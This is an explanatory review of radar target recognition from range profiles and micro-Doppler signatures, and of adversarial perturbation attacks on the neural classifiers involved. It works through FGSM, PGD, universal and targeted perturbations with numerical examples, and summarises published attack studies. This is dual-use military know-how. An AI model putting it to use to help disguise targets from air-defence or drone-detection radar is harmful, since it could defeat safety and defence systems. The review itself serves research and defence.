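# Adversarial perturbations against radar range-profile and micro-Doppler target classifiers

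## How radar identifies a target without making an image

Radar target recognition means identifying an object from the radio waves it reflects. An ordinary surveillance radar measures where an object is and how fast it is moving. A recognition system adds a label, such as the type of an aircraft, the identity of a ship, or whether an object is a drone or a bird. Many of these systems first build an image. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) does this using the radar's own movement past the scene, and inverse SAR (ISAR) uses the target's rotation. Both have to combine many pulses before the system can recognise the target.

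A radar can identify a target without making an image by using either of two kinds of measurement. A range profile (usually abbreviated HRRP, for high-resolution range profile) records the strength of the echo in successive thin slices of distance along the radar's line of sight. A micro-Doppler signature records the pattern of frequency shifts that the target's rotating, swinging or vibrating parts add to the echo. Neural networks now do much of the classification of both, and they share a weakness with networks that classify photographs. Someone who knows or can guess how the network computes its answer can calculate a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the answer wrong. Whether a real echo could carry such a change depends on the processing between the antenna and the network.

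Radars identify targets without an image mainly to save time. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a design for recognising targets under jamming, notes that SAR images need long coherent integration (the adding of many pulses in step), which range profiles avoid. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) adds that long-range surveillance radars scan large areas quickly and that mapping every target in two dimensions would take too much computation, so they commonly reduce the map to a one-dimensional profile along the line of sight.

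### From pulse to range profile

A radar finds distance by timing an echo. If the pulse lasts τ seconds, the echoes of two reflectors overlap unless the reflectors are more than cτ/2 apart along the line of sight, where c is the speed of light and the factor of two accounts for the round trip. A 10-nanosecond pulse would separate reflectors 1.5 m apart. But because a transmitter has limited peak power, such a short pulse would carry very little energy, and the echo from a distant target would be lost in the noise.

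Pulse compression gets round this. The radar transmits a long pulse whose frequency sweeps steadily across a band of width B, and the receiver correlates whatever comes back with a stored copy of that pulse. Each instant of the sweep has its own frequency, so the copy matches the echo only when the two line up almost exactly. The correlation squeezes the energy of the long pulse into a peak about 1/B seconds wide. The depth of one slice of the profile, a range cell, is therefore

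ΔR = c / 2B

and the length of the pulse drops out.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks for radar HRRP target recognition and rejection*, used measurements of three aircraft from a radar with a bandwidth of 400 MHz, which gives a range resolution of ΔR = 3×10⁸ / (2 × 4×10⁸) = 0.375 m. Each profile has 256 cells and covers 96 m. The largest aircraft in the set, the 36 m Yak-42 airliner, fills a little over a third of that window at most angles near the nose. The 14.4 m Cessna Citation business jet fills about 38 cells when viewed nose-on, and the remaining cells hold noise.

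A radar can also build a wide bandwidth from narrower pulses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated such a radar in *Robust Radar HRRP Recognition under Non-uniform Jamming*. It hops between 16 carrier frequencies, and each pulse covers 50 MHz. The processing corrects each pulse's spectrum for the target's movement between pulses, joins the spectra into an 800 MHz band, and takes an inverse Fourier transform. The resulting range cells are half as deep, at 0.1875 m, so the 30 m aircraft spans 160 of them.

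What a cell contains is less simple than "the amount of aircraft at that distance". Radar engineers describe a target as a collection of scattering centres, small parts such as an edge or an engine inlet that behave like point reflectors. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition*, write the value in cell d as

x_d = | Σᵢ σᵢ exp(jφᵢ) |,  with φᵢ = θᵢ − 4πΔrᵢ/λ

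The sum runs over the scattering centres in the cell. Each has a strength σᵢ, an initial phase θᵢ and a displacement Δrᵢ from the target's reference point along the line of sight; λ is the wavelength. The vertical bars take the magnitude, which discards a phase common to the whole target that depends only on its distance from the radar. The phases inside the sum still affect the magnitude. Two strong scattering centres in one cell can reinforce each other into a tall peak or cancel almost completely, depending on a difference in distance of less than a centimetre.

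GlobalSpec's *Introduction to Radar Target Recognition* gives two reasons why the length of a target in a range profile differs from its physical length. Some of the signal bounces between parts of the target before it returns, which delays it and makes the profile too long. Some parts also lie in the shadow of others and contribute little or nothing to the profile. Because the profile reduces a three-dimensional object to a single line, different targets can also produce similar profiles from certain directions.

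### Why one target has many profiles

Range profiles are extremely sensitive to the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar views the target. *Impaction Measurement of Target-Aspect Sensitivity on HRRP-Based RATR Techniques* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes three causes: the set of scattering centres changes, scattering centres migrate from one range cell to another, and the interference within a cell fluctuates. Simple geometry can be used to quantify the last two.

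Take a target whose scattering centres spread over L = 30 m across the line of sight, roughly the wingspan of a medium airliner. If it turns by a small angle δ (in radians), one wingtip moves closer to the radar relative to the other by Lδ. A wingtip scatterer shifts by a whole cell against its opposite number when Lδ = ΔR, so

δ = ΔR/L = 0.375/30 = 0.0125 radians, or about 0.7°.

Interference changes much sooner. For two scattering centres in the same cell but 30 m apart across the line of sight, the turn alters the difference in round-trip path by 2Lδ. The pair runs through a full cycle, from reinforcement through cancellation and back, when that difference has changed by one wavelength:

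δ = λ/2L = 0.03/60 = 0.0005 radians, or about 0.03°, at a wavelength of 3 cm.

Half that angle turns a peak into a gap. The two angles differ by a factor of 2ΔR/λ, here 25, so the widest pairs go through about 25 cycles of interference before any scatterer leaves its cell. (The aircraft radar of Wan and colleagues works at 5.52 GHz, a wavelength of 5.4 cm, which increases the 0.03° to about 0.05°.) Pairs closer together fluctuate more slowly, and a pair 3 m apart takes 0.3° to complete a cycle.

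These are worst cases, and a measured profile seldom changes beyond recognition every few hundredths of a degree. Zhang, Wei and Li (2012) studied this interference in *Analyses of the Spectra Features of Speckled HRRP*. In their analysis, two equally strong scattering centres in one cell cancel when their distances from the radar differ by an odd multiple of λ/4, and the cancellation can leave a false pair of peaks in the neighbouring cells. They turned a model in an anechoic chamber in steps of 0.2° and measured it between 8 and 12 GHz. Over the first four degrees no scattering centre left its cell, but the profile's match with the average profile for that sector still dipped at the predicted angles (1.4°, 1.8°, 3.2° and 4°). The average match stayed above 90% because the pairs responsible held only about 15% and 20% of the target's energy. In their simulations it fell below 90% once the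 cancelling pair held more than half. A target with many comparable scattering centres thus has a steadier profile than one with two or three dominant ones.

Outdoor data point the same way. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles*, drew on more than 900,000 profiles of over 700 ships, which a coastal radar collected over several months. Profiles of one ship at nearby aspect angles differ visibly in their peaks, and the three researchers repeat an earlier finding that a single degree can make a significant difference. The overall extent is far better behaved. For a ship of length L and width W at aspect angle a, it follows

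apparent length = L|cos a| + W|sin a|

so that a ship of 100 m by 15 m occupies 100 m end-on, 63 m at 60° and 15 m broadside. The measured extents track this curve closely, with departures for very small ships and near 180°, where the bridge probably gets in the way. A classifier therefore has one coarse feature that changes slowly and a wealth of fine ones that change fast, and nothing in ordinary training tells it which to rely on.

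One remedy is to give the classifier the aspect angle. In their study of aspect-aware classifiers, Brient and colleagues trained a residual network (a deep network whose layers add corrections to their own input) to identify 100 ships from single range profiles. Its accuracy rose from 64% to about 73% when it also received the angle. A radar in service has to estimate that angle, so they estimated it from the ship's track with a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy position measurements. Accuracy was then 67% to 68%. Some of the improvement may be spurious, because different ships in that set were seen over different spans of angles, so the angle alone hinted at the ship's identity. On a second set of 93 ships with more even coverage, the gain was smaller, from 74% to 79% with the true angle.

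Distance also changes the profile in two ways that are unrelated to the target's shape and so don't help identify it. If the target moves towards the radar between looks, or the tracker misjudges its position, the whole profile slides along the window of cells. The echo's power also falls with the fourth power of distance, so a target twice as far away returns a profile with a quarter of the amplitude. A network that had to learn to ignore both effects would need far more training data.

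Processing removes them before the classifier runs. Alignment slides each profile along the range axis until it best matches a reference, usually by finding the shift with the highest correlation. An alternative is to replace the profile by a quantity that sliding does not affect, such as its power spectrum; Zhang and colleagues found the power spectrum the least sensitive to interference of the spectral features they compared. Normalisation then divides the profile by its own L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values:

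x → x / √(Σ x_d²)

After this step every profile has a total energy of one, whatever the distance. Wan and colleagues apply both operations to all their data.

Normalisation makes each cell's value depend on all the others, which matters to anyone who wants to alter a profile from the outside. If a new reflector adds a single peak with as much energy as the rest of the target combined, every original cell in the normalised profile falls by 29%, though nothing at those distances has changed.

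### Doppler shift and micro-Doppler

The phase term 4πR/λ that makes scattering centres interfere also makes moving ones change the frequency of the echo. If the distance R shrinks at v metres per second, the phase advances by 4πv/λ radians per second, and dividing by 2π gives the Doppler shift

f = 2v/λ

which is positive for an approaching target. The same relation underlies ISAR imaging. On a body that turns at ω radians per second, a point at cross-range distance y moves along the line of sight at ωy, and TU Berlin's *ISAR (Inverse SAR)* uses y = λf/2ω to convert its Doppler shift back into a position.

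A part that rotates on a moving body approaches and recedes in turn. For a point at radius r on a rotor that makes n turns a second, with the radar in the plane of rotation,

f(t) = (2/λ) · [v + 2πnr · sin(2πnt)]

The first term is the Doppler shift of the body, and the second is a sine wave around it. If the radar looks from outside the plane of rotation, the sine term shrinks with the cosine of the elevation angle. It reaches zero when the radar looks along the axle, because the blade tip then moves neither toward the radar nor away from it.

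A small drone's propeller blade with a radius of 0.12 m, turning 100 times a second, has a tip speed of 2π × 100 × 0.12 = 75 m/s. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the tip's Doppler shift varies between plus and minus 2 × 75/0.03, or about 5 kHz. The blade's echo therefore spreads over about 10 kHz, and the radar has to send at least about 10,000 pulses a second to record it without folding one end of the band onto the other. The drone's body, flying at 10 m/s, produces a shift of 667 Hz. At a wavelength of 24 cm, the blade tip's shift would reach only about 630 Hz.

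The blade's echo is also faint. According to *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), the rotors can return 15 to 20 decibels less than the body, or between a thirtieth and a hundredth of the power, and the drone itself may be a very weak target. Carbon or plastic blades weaken the rotor echo further and blade guards can hide it, so the signature may be detectable only at short range. In towns, the rotating parts of air-conditioning units, generators and roof fans produce similar signatures. The drone's signature is still distinctive when it is present. The review's recordings of a DJI Inspire 2 quadcopter and a bird, both about 1.5 to 2 km from a staring L-band radar (wavelengths of roughly 15 to 30 cm), show lines placed symmetrically around the drone's body and none around the bird's.

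### Spectrogram and cadence-velocity diagram

A single Fourier transform of the whole recording would show which frequency shifts occurred and lose track of when. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) keeps both. It cuts the signal x into short overlapping pieces with a window function w and transforms each piece:

STFT(m, ω) = Σₙ x(n) · w(n − m) · exp(−jωn)

Here m is the window position and ω is the frequency. The spectrogram is the squared magnitude plotted against time and Doppler frequency.

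How a rotor appears depends on the length of the window. A window of T seconds separates frequencies about 1/T apart. A 2-millisecond window covers a fifth of a turn of the propeller above, and the tip traces its sine wave in frequency steps of 500 Hz. A 100-millisecond window covers ten turns, so the sine wave blurs together in time and regularly spaced lines appear instead. For a two-bladed propeller at 100 turns a second, the lines are 200 Hz apart because the echo repeats each time a blade passes. The drone recordings of Ahmad and colleagues show lines of this kind, whose layout depends on the number and length of the blades, the rotation rate, the wavelength and the viewing angle.

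People produce slower and more irregular patterns. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) used an open set of 1,752 recordings of six activities: walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. They added up the range cells to get one signal over time, transformed it with a 64-sample window that advanced 16 samples at a time, and resized the result to 128 by 128 points. Their networks received the real and imaginary parts of the transform as separate layers, which kept the phase that a spectrogram drops.

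A cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) shows how often each Doppler frequency recurs. It is the magnitude of a second Fourier transform, taken along the time axis of the spectrogram or the underlying complex map, separately for each Doppler frequency. If a walker's legs reach their top speed twice a second, the row for that speed has a peak at 2 Hz. Starting the recording a fraction of a second later changes only the phase of the second transform, which the magnitude removes, so the diagram hardly depends on when the movement began. This loss of timing information also affects resistance to adversarial perturbations.

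### The classifiers and their uses

Before neural networks, classifiers identified a target by comparing its range profile with stored ones. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (2023) describes the template matching typical of this method and SHARP, a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme on range-profile recognition. In Wan and colleagues' tests on three aircraft, choosing the stored profile with the highest correlation was right 62% of the time. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the range axis, reached 93%, and a variant that also received the phase relations between neighbouring cells reached 95%.

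Recurrent networks treat the profile as a sequence. Guo and colleagues cut the same aircraft profiles into 16 overlapping pieces of 30 cells and fed them one after another to a probabilistic recurrent model, which classified 94% correctly. Transformers, which weigh every part of the input against every other, are a more recent choice. Some systems combine several profiles from one track before classifying the target. Classifiers for spectrograms and cadence-velocity diagrams are usually two-dimensional convolutional networks of the kind used for photographs, such as AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

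The accuracies above deserve some caution because the aircraft set has three very different targets, little noise, and training data that cover nearly all the aspect angles in the test. With 100 ships, many close in size, a good network without the aspect angle reached 64% accuracy. The two kinds of signature also partly overlap. In the aircraft set, the plain convolutional network mistook the Cessna for an An-26, a propeller aircraft, in 11.5% of cases. Wan and colleagues attribute the confusion to the An-26's propellers, which modulate its echo and make its range profile unstable.

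The oldest use is air defence, where operators need to know the type of an aircraft detected at long range before they can judge the threat. Coastal and naval radars also identify ships, but decoys make this harder. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026) observe in *P-SER* that a group of reflectors can produce a few concentrated peaks much like those of a ship. Drone detection around airports and military bases relies on micro-Doppler together with the target's speed, height and path. It must distinguish drones from very large numbers of harmless objects, and a false alarm can close an airport. The staring radar that Ahmad and colleagues used at six sites in Britain and France formed between 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour on average, hardly any of them drones. Indoor monitoring of people, for instance to detect a fall, uses micro-Doppler at short range.

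### Adversarial perturbations

Crude interference can defeat any of these classifiers. Wang and colleagues added noise jamming to simulated raw echoes of six aircraft. When the jamming was 100,000 times stronger than the echo, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell to 16.7%, the same as random guessing. An adversarial perturbation is instead designed to cause a wrong answer while changing the input as little as possible.

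Let x be the input to the classifier, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ while the size of δ stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. "Size" can mean several things:

- An L∞ budget limits the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Every range cell or spectrogram point may change a little.
- An L2 budget limits the changes taken together, √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε. For a range profile this caps the energy of the perturbation, however the attacker distributes it.
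- A sparse budget limits how many values may change, and often leaves the size of each change free or caps it separately. Its nearest physical counterpart is a handful of added reflectors.

The same perturbation budget ε can allow very different changes depending on the norm used to measure it. If every cell of a 256-cell profile with a total energy of one changes by 0.01, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.01 × √256 = 0.16, and its energy is 2.6% of the profile's. If the target's energy is spread evenly over 80 cells, each has a value of about 0.11, so the perturbation changes them by about 9%. It also changes the 176 cells that contain no target. Values of ε from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each study states the norm and how it scaled the input.

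To find a good δ, the attacker uses the machinery that trained the network. Training minimises a loss J(x, y), typically −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label; it is 0.01 when the network is 99% sure of the right answer and 2.3 when it gives that answer only 10%. The gradient ∇ₓJ states how fast the loss rises with each value of the input. For small changes,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ δᵢ · (∇ₓJ)ᵢ

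Under an L∞ budget the sum is largest when every δᵢ takes the full value ε with the sign of its gradient. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

A signed-gradient step requires one gradient computation and raises the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Tiny changes can suffice because this sum includes every input value, and the input of Czerkawski and colleagues has 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 values. Under an L2 budget, the best single step follows the gradient itself, δ = ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂, and puts most of the change where the network is most sensitive.

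FGSM trusts the straight-line approximation all the way to the edge of the budget, and deep networks are not that straight. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues made the standard test in 2017, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Π denotes projection, which moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. For an L∞ budget, it clips each value to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, where xᵢ is the original value. For an L2 budget, it scales the whole perturbation down to length ε. An attack on a range profile should also clip at zero, since no cell can have a negative magnitude. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may try several. Czerkawski and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps and limited each change to 0.1.

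Both formulas apply to the numbers that enter the classifier, after the echo has been compressed, aligned and normalised, or passed through an STFT. They omit the constraints that these steps and the physics of the echo place on an attacker who can only modify the target or transmit their own signal.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the classifier's internal parameters, which FGSM and PGD need to compute the gradient. A black-box attack works without these parameters. The attacker may be able to submit many inputs and observe the outputs, though this is hard to do with somebody else's radar. Otherwise, they train their own classifier for the same task, called a surrogate model, and compute the perturbation on that. The perturbation may transfer, meaning that it also works on the real classifier. How well it transfers depends on how closely the surrogate's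 training data and design resemble those of the real classifier.

The formulas above produce an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack wants a particular one, such as a fighter that passes for an airliner. It replaces the correct label by the desired label y* and goes downhill instead of up:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*)) )

This is generally harder, because only one of the wrong answers will do.

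All of these compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on many inputs. The attacker finds it by raising the average loss over a large collection of examples under the same budget. It usually needs a larger ε to succeed as often, but it has an advantage in radar that it lacks with stored photographs, because the attacker does not know exactly which profile the radar will receive. A 30 m target turning at one degree a second rotates through 0.03°, a full interference cycle, in about 30 milliseconds, and a perturbation that fits only one profile may go out of date about as quickly.

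## Computing small changes that fool range-profile classifiers

A classifier simple enough to work through by hand shows why a very small perturbation can be enough. Suppose it separates two aircraft by multiplying each of the 256 cells of a range profile by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

A positive score s means a Yak-42 airliner and a negative one a Cessna. Some of the weights are positive and some negative, and their mean absolute value is 0.1. To lower the score, an attacker takes ε away from every cell with a positive weight and adds ε to every cell with a negative weight, so that all 256 changes push the same way. With ε = 0.01 the score falls by

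ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 0.01 × 256 × 0.1 = 0.256

To get the same drop by changing one cell of average weight, the attacker would have to change it by 2.56. No cell of a normalised profile can exceed 1, and an added echo of that strength would have 6.55 times the energy of the whole target. Normalisation would then shrink the echo to 0.93 and every other cell to 36% of its former value, leaving a profile that is little more than a single spike.

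Between these extremes, the change per cell and the total energy both fall in proportion to the number of cells:

| Cells changed | Change in each cell | Energy of the perturbation, relative to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 655% |
| 10 | 0.256 | 66% |
| 80 | 0.032 | 8.2% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 2.6% |

An average cell of a 30 m target has a value of about 0.11, with the target's energy spread over 80 cells. An attack on all 256 cells is therefore barely visible on a plot, while an attack on ten cells changes each by more than twice that value. An attacker would pick the cells with the largest weights, but even a cell with a weight of 0.5 would need a change of 0.51, several times the height of an ordinary peak.

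Random noise of the same size moves the score much less, because most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights are equal in size and each cell changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × √256 = 0.016, a sixteenth of the adversarial effect. The ratio of the adversarial effect to the random one grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a classifier can tolerate a good deal of receiver noise and still fail under a much weaker adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues made essentially this argument when they introduced FGSM. It also applies to a deep network when the steps are small enough that the network is approximately linear, with the gradient in place of the weights.

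The attacker loses some of this advantage in a range profile because no cell can go below zero. With a 30 m target in the window, 176 cells hold only noise. If those cells were practically empty and half had positive weights, the attacker could not lower those 88 cells, and the score would fall by 0.168 instead of 0.256.

### The first attacks on aircraft profiles

Yuan, Wan and Chen applied the idea to range profiles in 2019, in *Robust Attack on Deep Learning Based Radar HRRP Target Recognition*. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) review attacks on radar classifiers and defences against them in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, and describe the 2019 paper as the first to use the standard photograph attacks against a range-profile classifier. The attack was white-box and untargeted, and it changed every cell of the profile fed to a convolutional network that the researchers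 had designed and trained on three aircraft. In the example that Gao and colleagues reproduce, the perturbation makes the network label an An-26, a twin-engined propeller transport, as a Yak-42.

The An-26 is about 24 m long and the Yak-42 about 36 m. Seen nose-on, they would fill roughly 63 and 97 range cells, so an operator could often tell their profiles apart by length alone. The network's mistake suggests its decision depended heavily on finer features.

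Yuan, Wan and Chen modified FGSM so that the perturbation would still work if it arrived in slightly the wrong cells or at the wrong strength. With the linear classifier, a perturbation that arrives at 70% of its intended strength lowers the score by 0.18 instead of 0.26, and the attacker can allow for that with a larger ε. An error in position weakens the attack more. If the weights of neighbouring cells have unrelated signs, a shift of one cell produces a random change of about 0.016 in the score, no better than noise. Convolutional networks are less sensitive to such shifts because their filters respond similarly at neighbouring positions, but many end in layers that depend on position.

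A general remedy is to compute the perturbation over many distorted copies of the input. If T stands for a random shift or change of strength, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises the average loss

E_T [ J(T(x + δ), y) ],  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This method, known as expectation over transformation, draws a few random distortions at each step, computes the gradient for each and updates the perturbation using the average. Changes that help only at one exact position tend to cancel out. The resulting perturbation is weaker at the ideal position than one made for that position alone, but it loses less of its effect when it shifts. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply the method to another radar task, recognizing types of jamming from the received signal before pulse compression. Their random distortions combine time shifts of up to 2% of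 a segment's length, added noise and phase rotations.

Jinwei Wan, a co-author of the 2019 attack, extended this work in a 2020 doctoral thesis at Xidian University. The thesis covers targeted and untargeted attacks, which are again white-box and perturb every range cell of the input to a convolutional network. According to Gao and colleagues, its main addition was a universal perturbation found by optimisation. The usual way to find such a perturbation is to run PGD with the gradient averaged over many training profiles.

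The average gradient is large only where the gradients of different profiles agree. In the two-aircraft linear classifier they agree completely because the same weights apply to every profile, so the sign pattern that lowers the score of one Yak-42 profile lowers the score of all of them. In a deep network the gradient changes from profile to profile, so the success of a universal perturbation roughly measures how similar the network's weaknesses are across aspect angles. This similarity matters a great deal when the profile changes within milliseconds.

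### Huang's four algorithms

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) described the vulnerability of range-profile classifiers as an open question in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, though the conference paper by Yuan, Wan and Chen had appeared the year before. Huang and colleagues considered attackers who accept any wrong label and attackers who want a particular one, with perturbations that have to fool the network on either one profile or many. They proposed a separate algorithm for each of the four combinations, and they call a perturbation made for one profile "fine-grained".

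**Untargeted, one profile: binary search.** An attacker who has fixed the direction of a perturbation, for example the sign of the gradient, still has to decide how far to go. Binary search finds nearly the smallest sufficient ε by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the linear classifier gives a Yak-42 profile a score of 0.2. The label flips once ε exceeds 0.2/25.6, or 0.0078, but the attacker knows only that 0 is too little and 0.04 is enough. The search goes as follows:

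1. At ε = 0.02 the score falls by 0.512 and the label flips, so the attacker tries less.
2. At 0.01 it falls by 0.256, and the label still flips.
3. At 0.005 it falls by only 0.128 and the label holds, so the threshold must lie between 0.005 and 0.01.
4. At 0.0075 the label holds again.
5. At 0.00875 it flips.
6. At 0.008125 it flips, which leaves an interval from 0.0075 to 0.008125.

Six trials narrow the interval to a sixty-fourth of its original width, and each trial requires only one run of the classifier and no new gradient. The search also gives each profile its own threshold, which is more informative than the share of profiles that fail at one fixed ε. It assumes that once the label has flipped, it stays flipped at every larger ε, which is true for a linear classifier. In a deep network, the straight line may pass through another label's region and return to the correct one, so the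 search can find a crossing that is not the nearest. A different direction might also have needed a smaller change.

A targeted attack on a single profile uses repeated steps to push it toward a chosen wrong label. Suppose a network gives a profile scores of 2.0 for Yak-42 (the correct label), 1.4 for An-26 and 0.5 for Cessna. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as it closes the gap of 0.6 between the top two scores, and the resulting label will most likely be An-26. An attacker who wants the Cessna label has to close a gap of 1.5 and keep An-26 from getting the highest score along the way.

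Repeated steps handle this because the gradient changes as the scores do. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities of 56% for the Yak-42, 31% for the An-26 and 13% for the Cessna. When the attacker minimises −ln p, where p is the Cessna's probability, the gradient gives a weight of 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 to raising the Cessna's score, 0.56 to lowering the Yak-42's and 0.31 to lowering the An-26's. If the An-26 takes the lead after a few steps, its probability rises and later steps put more weight on lowering its score. A single large step would keep the original proportions and could make the classifier choose an aircraft other than the Cessna.

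To make one untargeted perturbation for many profiles, Huang and colleagues combine several perturbations made for single profiles. The simplest way to combine them is to average them. Each perturbation can be thought of as a part common to all profiles plus a remainder specific to its own profile. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and, if the remainders are independent, shrinks them by the square root of the number of perturbations. With a hundred perturbations, the remainders shrink to a tenth of their original size. The attacker then scales the average up until it reaches the maximum allowed size.

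Whether a useful common part exists depends on the target and the processing. The interference peaks of an aircraft change within hundredths of a degree and probably contribute little. But alignment puts the aircraft in roughly the same part of the window every time, and its overall extent changes slowly with aspect angle. A perturbation that raises the cells just beyond the nose and tail of a short aircraft could therefore make it look longer over many degrees. Wan's optimisation would find this pattern more directly than averaging separate solutions, because it measures the loss on all the profiles at every step. An average of separate solutions might not work on any of the profiles.

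**Scaling a targeted perturbation to many profiles.** The last algorithm enlarges a perturbation made for one profile. This always works in the linear classifier. If the scores of the Yak-42 profiles range from 0.2 to 0.8, a perturbation with ε = 0.0078 that is just large enough for the lowest-scoring profile will, when enlarged fourfold, make the classifier label them all as Cessnas. The attacker needs no collection of profiles and does the gradient work only once. PatSnap's *HRRP targeted adversarial sample generation method based on deep learning*, a patent summary, describes the same combination of repeated steps for one profile and scaling for many, and lists high computational efficiency as an advantage.

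A universal perturbation needs a larger budget. An ε of 0.031 in each of 256 cells amounts to a quarter of the profile's energy, about ten times the 2.6% in the opening example. In a deep network, the direction that suits one profile is partly wrong for the next, so the perturbation may have to be larger still. A large enough perturbation will break almost any classifier, so a targeted universal attack is impressive only if it produces the chosen label at a strength where random noise has little effect.

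Huang and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise and found that the perturbations harmed recognition more. They also found that the universal perturbations worked on other profiles and transferred to other networks. They tested white-box and black-box attacks, all at the classifier's input, on a convolutional network of their own design and a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit of the first layer. The abstract describes the outcome as "certain aggressiveness" but gives no success rate or perturbation budget. Gao and colleagues give no success rates either in their account of range-profile attacks. The qualitative result is credible because it agrees with the linear argument and with long experience on photographs, but it does not show how strong a perturbation has to be.

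### From one network to another

Whether most of these attacks would be useful against a real radar depends on whether they transfer to networks other than the one they were computed for. Gao and colleagues point out that the two sides in military target recognition have little advance knowledge of each other, and that the attacker gets no feedback from the classifier. The review adds that perturbations computed with full knowledge of one network usually fool that network often but transfer poorly. Attackers can improve transfer by accepting less success on the original network, but the extra computation is hard to fit into a live engagement. This is a practical reason to use universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare beforehand.

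The transfer that Huang and colleagues report between a convolutional network and a fully connected one is encouraging for an attacker, because the two designs are quite different. But in laboratory tests of this kind, both networks usually learn from the same recordings, and part of the transfer may come from peculiarities of those recordings. A real attacker would have a harder task, because they would have to collect profiles of the same targets with a different radar, perhaps with another bandwidth, and would not know how the defender aligns them.

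The most extensive recent test of transfer on one-dimensional radar signals concerns jamming. Xing and colleagues trained nine convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks to recognise types of jamming, then computed perturbations on each and tested them on the other eight, giving 72 pairs. They argue that methods built for photographs transfer badly here because the perturbation is fitted to the exact positions and local filters of the surrogate model. They therefore cut the signal into segments along the time axis and optimise each separately, under random shifts, noise and phase rotations, so that the perturbation cannot depend on how one network links distant parts of the signal. Averaged over all pairs, the success rate was 10.36% higher than that of the best earlier method.

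That experiment used a simulated complex signal, before pulse compression and before taking the magnitude, which discards the phase. The labels were kinds of jamming, not aircraft, so the result cannot replace a transfer test on range profiles. The idea behind it could still apply, since profiles are also one-dimensional and also shift. Cutting a profile into segments might work less well, because a network can learn the target's length, which no short segment contains.

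### All cells or selected cells

Gao and colleagues divide the attacks on range profiles into those that change every cell and those that change selected cells. The three attacks described so far change every cell. Gao and colleagues consider them simple and say they require little computation, because the attacker only has to adapt a method for photographs from two dimensions to one, but the perturbations are hard to turn into signals. The selected-cell group contains one attack, by Du and colleagues (2022), who search for the most vulnerable cells and have a jammer put pulses into them.

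The review also gives a reason to confine the changes to the target's own cells, where the echo is strong. In the rest of the window the echo is weak and conditions change quickly, so a perturbation that depends on the exact contents of a background cell has little stable signal to rely on. In the linear example, each change has to be 3.2 times as large if it is confined to 80 target cells instead of all 256, and 25.6 times as large with only ten, but the attacker has to control far fewer values.

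An L∞ budget is a poor basis for comparing the two groups. It rates the ten-cell attack as 25.6 times worse than the attack on all cells. The ten-cell attack is only about five times worse when measured by the square root of its energy, and it is far better when measured by the number of cells changed. Which attack is better depends on what the attacker can physically do, and measurements at the classifier's input can't determine that.

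The four attacks in Gao and colleagues' table of range-profile work compare as follows:

| Attack | Cells changed | Attacker's knowledge | Networks | Profiles | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Wan and Chen (2019) | All | White-box | Own convolutional network | Three aircraft | Untargeted |
| Wan (2020) | All | White-box | Own convolutional network | Three aircraft | Targeted and untargeted |
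| Huang and colleagues | All | White-box and black-box | Own convolutional network, fully connected network | Derived from radar images of ground vehicles | Targeted and untargeted |
| Du and colleagues (2022) | Selected | White-box and black-box | AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet, InceptionNet | Three aircraft | Targeted and untargeted |

### Three aircraft and some ground vehicles

Four attacks on range profiles are few compared with the 14 on radar images that the same review lists. Three of the four use the same three aircraft (the Yak-42, the Cessna Citation S/II and the An-26), and Wan co-wrote two of the four.

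The aircraft set is useful here because its profiles come from flying aircraft and contain receiver noise and modulation from the An-26's propellers, which a simulation might leave out. But it has only three targets, and they are very different. Nose-on, length alone separates them, so a network can use an easy feature and its scores for the right label may lie far from the boundary. That would make the set harder to attack than a realistic one with a dozen similar fighters. The success rates of targeted attacks, however, overstate how well those attacks work. With only two wrong labels, a random mistake falls on the desired one half the time, compared with about once in 99 mistakes when there are 100 labels. Some labels are also easier to reach than others, since the plain convolutional network of Wan and colleagues often mistook the Cessna for an An-26 without any attack.

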